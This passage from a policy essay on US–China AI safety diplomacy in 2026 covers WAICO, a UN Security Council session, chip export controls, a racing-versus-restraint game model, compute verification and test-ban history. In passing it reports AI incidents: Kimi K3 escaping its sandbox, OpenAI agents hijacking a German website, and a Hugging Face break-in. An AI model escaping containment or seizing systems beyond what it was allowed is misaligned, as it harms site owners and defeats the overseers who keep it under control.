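WAICO's budget does not appear to be public. Official summaries of its charter explain its aims but not how members will vote, what they will pay or what they must do. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

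A more detailed summary comes from the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, six of which belong to WAICO. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI and widening access to the technology among WAICO's objectives. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source AI. Members could use the standards work to agree on safety tests, but the summary does not mention testing frontier models or investigating accidents.

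WAICO is therefore mainly about access and development. At the launch, Xi presented it as a way to "answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This emphasis suits most members. Togo, for example, has no frontier developer to regulate but could gain a lot from affordable models and trained engineers. This help could also include safety, and Yao et al. list safety evaluation tools among developing countries' needs.

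The United States did not join WAICO, and neither did any other major Western democracy. American officials object to global governance, especially under Chinese leadership. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Trump's AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. European governments already have the EU's AI Act and the G7, and analysts cited by TNW describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside those frameworks. Without the United States, WAICO would have no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google even if its members adopted safety rules.

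### The UN week of September 2026

On 22 September António Guterres, in his last address to world leaders as UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing of AI" and a future without killer robots. Less than an hour later, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who say "AI is going to kill us all" with those who had warned about climate change. *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also promised to make sure the United States won the race for superintelligence.

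The next day France convened a Security Council session on AI, and three company heads asked governments for different things.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that governments start small, with the ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

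OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that "labs in San Francisco" should not make the most important decisions alone.

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face thought control of AI by a few companies and countries was more dangerous than powerful AI. He defended open models, which his company hosts. Roytburg points out that Amodei and Altman had commercial interests too, because well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing requirements the two men proposed.

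Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and criticised unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He asked countries to promote open-source models. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

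Reuters describes the two governments as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces, but the delegates' speeches suggest a narrower disagreement. Kratsios opposed any new global rules, while Fu objected to a small group of countries controlling the technology. In their reported remarks, neither accepted Amodei's verification idea or offered to limit companies in his own country.

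There is no sign that the session led to a resolution. The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. In 2004 the council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all countries to have laws that stop nonstate actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could adopt a similar resolution on using AI to make such weapons. Each country would enforce the resolution through its own courts, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors.

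Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain will seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development when it leads the G20 in 2027.

### Does China's support cost it anything?

China's support has been consistent. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned the Security Council about terrorist misuse of AI and said the technology must stay under human control. On 24 November 2026, Fu called the UN the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China also voted for a panel that went on to study loss of control, and hosting WAICO will presumably require money and staff.

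But none of the bodies China supports can inspect a Chinese model or stop its release. The UN panel could embarrass Moonshot or DeepSeek with a critical report, but it could not make them change anything. China also benefits from its definition of good governance. In the November debate, Fu asked countries not to stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers. Those requests would help China's campaign against American chip controls. China declined to endorse the more detailed texts on military AI that other governments wrote.

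China's support is therefore substantive on access to AI, where it has built an institution and persuaded dozens of countries to join. On safety, Beijing has given up almost nothing so far. It could change that without waiting for Washington. For example, it could let testers from other WAICO members examine Chinese frontier models before companies publish the weights, or tell those members about incidents like Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox. Either step would risk delaying or embarrassing Chinese companies, so it would be much better evidence of support for safety than another speech.

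### Is the American refusal indifference?

Some of the US administration's opposition to global rules seems to come from disbelief in large-scale dangers. CSIS makes this connection, and reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Trump's speech to the General Assembly also suggests this link.

Yet the Trump administration has also tried other approaches. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown but still set up a pre-release review that is voluntary in name only. The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue two days before Trump denounced a globalist scheme.

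The United States also works with allies. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together, and both belong to an international network of government testing bodies that started in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, but its members still compare methods for testing advanced models.

A good argument for these smaller arrangements is that American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the danger without the consent of almost 200 others. A preference for other routes is therefore a plausible explanation for American policy on hacking, where Washington has a review, a testing body and a proposed alert system. It explains much less about loss of control, which neither Trump's June order nor the published texts on the dialogue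 mention.

Talks between two governments also leave out many of the countries that could be harmed. The German Marshall Fund's article links to a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. Germany would not be part of a warning channel between Washington and Beijing.

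## Why does so little of the talk become policy?

Rivalry is the best explanation for why neither government will slow its own AI companies, but it doesn't explain well the lack of smaller measures that a government can adopt without its rival's help, such as tests for biological misuse or a duty to report accidents. Domestic politics and doubt about the danger explain more of that lack. A more hopeful view is that early arms control seemed to achieve just as little, and that the AI talks need more time.

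### The race

Bessent put the argument most bluntly on 8 September 2026, twelve days before he opened the AI dialogue. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The race is military as well as economic, because the same model can speed up research and help run a war.

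To illustrate this reasoning, the table uses invented numbers for two countries that each choose between restraint and racing. Each number is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice.

| | Other country restrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the other country will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though both countries would do better if both held back.

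If the danger of an accident lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, and restraint is the better choice once *p* is above one-half. The government at 60 percent would switch to restraint. Bessent would still race, because he puts the chance of Chinese restraint near zero, where racing is worth about 1 and restraint about 0.

His argument therefore depends heavily on a belief about China that he may not have tested. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress urged American officials to ask directly whether China was open to ways of pacing AI development, but neither government has reported that anyone did.

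The model leaves out a great deal. It treats each country as one player, although companies within each country also race each other. It has only one round, while real governments can respond to each other's earlier choices. It has no option for partial restraint, such as waiting 60 days before using a new model to build the next. It also ignores the harm that one country's accident could do to the other. Subtracting 1 from every original outcome in which either country races would account for this harm, and the threshold would again be one-half.

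The most important omission is measures worth taking alone. A country that screens DNA orders or makes its developers seal their test environments is safer whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to guess *p*. The race can explain why neither government has limited the pace of AI development, but not why American law still lets private buyers order unscreened DNA.

### Chips, blacklists and talks in 2026

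The two governments moved towards talks on AI safety in the same months that they fought over chips and companies.

| 2026 | AI talks | Chips and companies |
|---|---|---|
| January | None | Washington eases sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| May | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue | A US memo reaffirms the ban on selling China the newer Blackwell chips |
| June | None | The Pentagon expands its list of "Chinese military companies", and Beijing retaliates |
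| July | None | The White House accuses Moonshot of using banned chips and copying a US model |
| September | First session, and a promise of an incident channel | No easing of export controls |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Washington restricts remote use of chips and blacklists seven companies |

The chip sales complicate the idea that the two countries are simply racing each other. Nvidia's H200 chip can train advanced models, yet the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export-control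 bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Beijing then held back imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and Nvidia later stopped shipping without explaining why. So the United States gave up some of its advantage for sales and China gave up some speed for self-reliance, but neither has made a comparable sacrifice for safety.

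In November the United States tightened its controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the existing controls on shipments did not clearly prevent. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, which equals roughly 760 H200s. Most shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too.

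The Commerce Department announced the rule as Trump was leaving for Asia, and it took effect on the day he met Xi. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury leads the AI dialogue, so the officials who want China's cooperation on safety also wrote the newest limit on Chinese AI.

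### Is safety a cover for containment?

Many Chinese officials and writers suspect that the United States is using AI safety to contain China. In a July speech, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned before the September session that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. As conditions for talks, the account said the United States should distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition and show that any rules bind its own companies.

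Chinese officials have good reason to be suspicious of American chip controls, which are meant to preserve a lead over China and appear to work. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The day after Washington announced the November rule, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

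The suspicion is much weaker when applied to safety rules, because American safety measures have so far restricted American companies more than Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress points out that the Trump administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its review framework. In June the administration took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, while Americans could still download Chinese models.

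Fear of containment did not keep Beijing away from the talks either. Chen reports that Chinese officials treated the dialogue as a major result of the September summit, two months after the accusations against Moonshot. The fear may explain why China won't accept an American list of dangerous abilities, but not why the Cyberspace Administration of China hasn't written its own list and added it to the filing test for chatbots.

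### Would cooperation help China catch up?

American officials have the opposite worry. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia chips and used banned chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) adds that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the charge.

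Bessent later floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Chen reports that before the September session, American officials wanted to raise distillation in the safety talks. That put a commercial grievance on the agenda of talks about shared dangers, which the CCTV account had warned against.

The complaint about distillation is probably justified, even if the case against Moonshot is unproven. A source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Moonshot's rival Zhipu. If that is right, Zhipu had probably been relying on stronger models' answers to train it.

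Some American politicians fear that talks would make such copying easier. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that a dialogue with China would probably involve "intellectual property theft". The Center for American Progress counters that methods for controlling AI are not a lasting competitive advantage, so both countries should publish them. That argument is too simple, because training models on human feedback, which began partly as safety research, also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

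Other exchanges carry much less risk. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggest comparing the best ways to test whether models will help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Officials could do this without handing over a model or explaining how to train one. American fears are a good reason to choose topics carefully, but they don't explain why neither government has published a contact point for AI incidents.

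One could also defend the chip controls as a safety measure. If Moonshot releases a new open-weight model every 12 months instead of every six, defenders have longer to repair their systems. A longer lead would also let American companies slow down with less fear of losing it. But Chinese developers say that a shortage of chips leaves them less computing power for safety tests. The controls could give the United States useful time, but Washington has not used that time to require its own developers to prevent loss of control.

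### The trade bargain

Thorbecke argues that governments should not trade "tariff truces and chip access" for promises about AI risks. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, wanted both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington announced the November rule three days before the leaders met.

According to Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) in *CEIAS Considers*, the AI dialogue depends on the trade consultations in which it takes place, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

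So far, however, the trade truce has more clearly delayed restrictions on Chinese companies than safety measures. In June the Trump administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to prevent a "blow up" in relations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, after the leaders had met.

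The 2024 talks in Geneva took place outside any trade negotiation and achieved no more. Keeping AI talks separate from trade might make them less fragile, but would not by itself give the governments more to agree on.

### Politics in Washington and Beijing

In Washington, it is easier to be tough on China than on American AI companies. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, while no frontier safety bill has reached a vote. Senators' views on the AI talks don't follow party lines. In May, James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did not.

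Huang's lobbying helped to loosen controls on the H200. When the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, American technology companies objected, and it has not done so. Trump abandoned a planned signing of his AI order in May and signed a similar one in June, which suggests that even fairly modest rules depended on who had last persuaded him.

Outsiders can see much less of the argument in Beijing. Xiao wrote in September that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposals. Chinese leaders want fast growth and technological independence, and state media have carried articles against passing an AI law too soon. But the party also has a strong interest in its own survival. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably fear an uncontrollable American model more than a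 Chinese one. That would give Beijing a reason to seek limits mainly on American companies.

In early September, less than three weeks before their first session on AI risks, the United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The text discourages new rules specifically for AI. Their agreement on this makes it harder to explain by mistrust alone why so little of the talk becomes policy.

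### Could either side check a limit?

Jake Sullivan, who negotiated with Beijing as Joe Biden's national security adviser, considers verification harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) points out that inspectors can count missiles but can't count algorithms or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. Most proposals therefore involve checking something physical. Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of specialised chips, and there are three main ways to track them.

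**A chip registry** would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. A government could start one for new chips now, because only a few factories make the best ones and every sale leaves records. One Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. The November rule already makes overseas data centres identify the end users they serve in China and some other countries. But American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it only in late 2026. A registry would also have to cover chips made by Chinese companies, which Washington has no power to register.

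**Data-centre inspections** would check the registry against the chips actually in a building. Large sites are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. Visiting them requires no new technology. In 2025 Commerce Department agents and Singapore's police made on-site checks of Megaspeed, with the host government's consent. It is much harder to find out what the chips are computing without exposing a company's models or a military's secrets. Neither the United States nor China has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

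**On-chip reporting** would have the hardware produce a record that its owner can't forge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers reports on how much computing a training run used, where it took place and how the chips were connected, but lists open questions about how to build such a system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor that would watch each AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, but inspectors can't use it yet because it is only a design.

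Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could do this. But Chinese regulators had summoned the company that July over suspected tracking features and "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China. Chinese officials could see a device that reassures Washington as a spying tool, unless both governments could examine its design.

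All three methods also have gaps, because a developer that trains more efficiently needs fewer chips, and a copied model needs no new training run. The available tools could support a rough limit on the largest training projects within a few years, but not a promise that no one is building a dangerous model.

This is a good explanation for the lack of a treaty on AI development, but it doesn't excuse the state of the incident channel, which needs staff and a definition before it needs inspectors.

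### Do the governments believe the danger is large?

Trump and Kratsios have both played down the largest dangers, as have some Chinese writers. Sullivan says honest opinion ranges from expecting AI to spread over decades to expecting a superintelligence explosion within a few years. A government that expects a slow spread has little reason to accept expensive limits now.

Doubt about the dangers fits the pattern of American policy quite well. Washington acted on hacking within two months of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities the government could test. It has done far less about loss of control, where the worst outcomes are still predictions. But even the Hugging Face break-in in July led to no federal rule on loss of control.

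Chinese officials now seem to believe that losing control of AI is a real danger. The country's cyberspace regulator has publicly warned of "extreme" risks from it, yet the official guidance on it is still voluntary. This seems to be because officials don't yet have good tests for the danger, or don't want to slow companies that are behind their American rivals.

The next serious AI incident could help show whether doubt or rivalry is the main obstacle. If it is doubt, clear evidence of harm should lead to binding rules fairly quickly, at least within each country. If rivalry matters more, both governments will issue stronger warnings, blame each other and keep their companies developing AI at the same pace.

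### Early arms control also looked like empty talk

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although two years earlier it was easy to doubt that their talks would succeed. They had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958 and had all stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. The Cuban missile crisis came a year later, less than a year before the treaty was signed.

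The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty without agreeing on how to check for underground nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. So the negotiators left underground tests out and banned the tests each country could detect from outside the other's territory. AI negotiators could likewise start with limits they can check.

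Sullivan says Biden's officials needed over a year to get China to agree to one sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, partly because Russia had opposed similar wording and China did not want to be seen disagreeing with Moscow. By that standard, it would be unfair to expect much from a dialogue that was only 11 weeks old in early December 2026.

The comparison has weaknesses. People remember the negotiations that succeeded, but the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, in 1946, failed. AI also leaves less time to negotiate. The test-ban talks took almost five years, in which Moonshot, at its usual pace, would put out about ten major releases.

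The test-ban talks also left evidence of progress long before the treaty. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed in less than two months on a design for a detection network, with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Their governments then argued for years, but about a specific joint document.

The AI dialogue has produced nothing like that yet. By the end of 2027, slow progress should have left some of these signs:

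- a session attended by named officials who test AI models
- a joint method for testing one dangerous ability, even a narrow one
- a published definition of an incident, followed by an exercise or a real warning
- a new domestic rule that officials connect to something they learned in the talks
- a meeting that goes ahead despite a new dispute over chips or tariffs

Another promise to keep AI under human control would not count as progress, because both governments could make it without changing anything. They could be making progress in private, but officials could still reveal that a technical group had met without revealing what it discussed. If the two governments have produced only leaders' meetings and repeated statements by the end of 2027, the comparison with 1958 will no longer be a good reason for patience.
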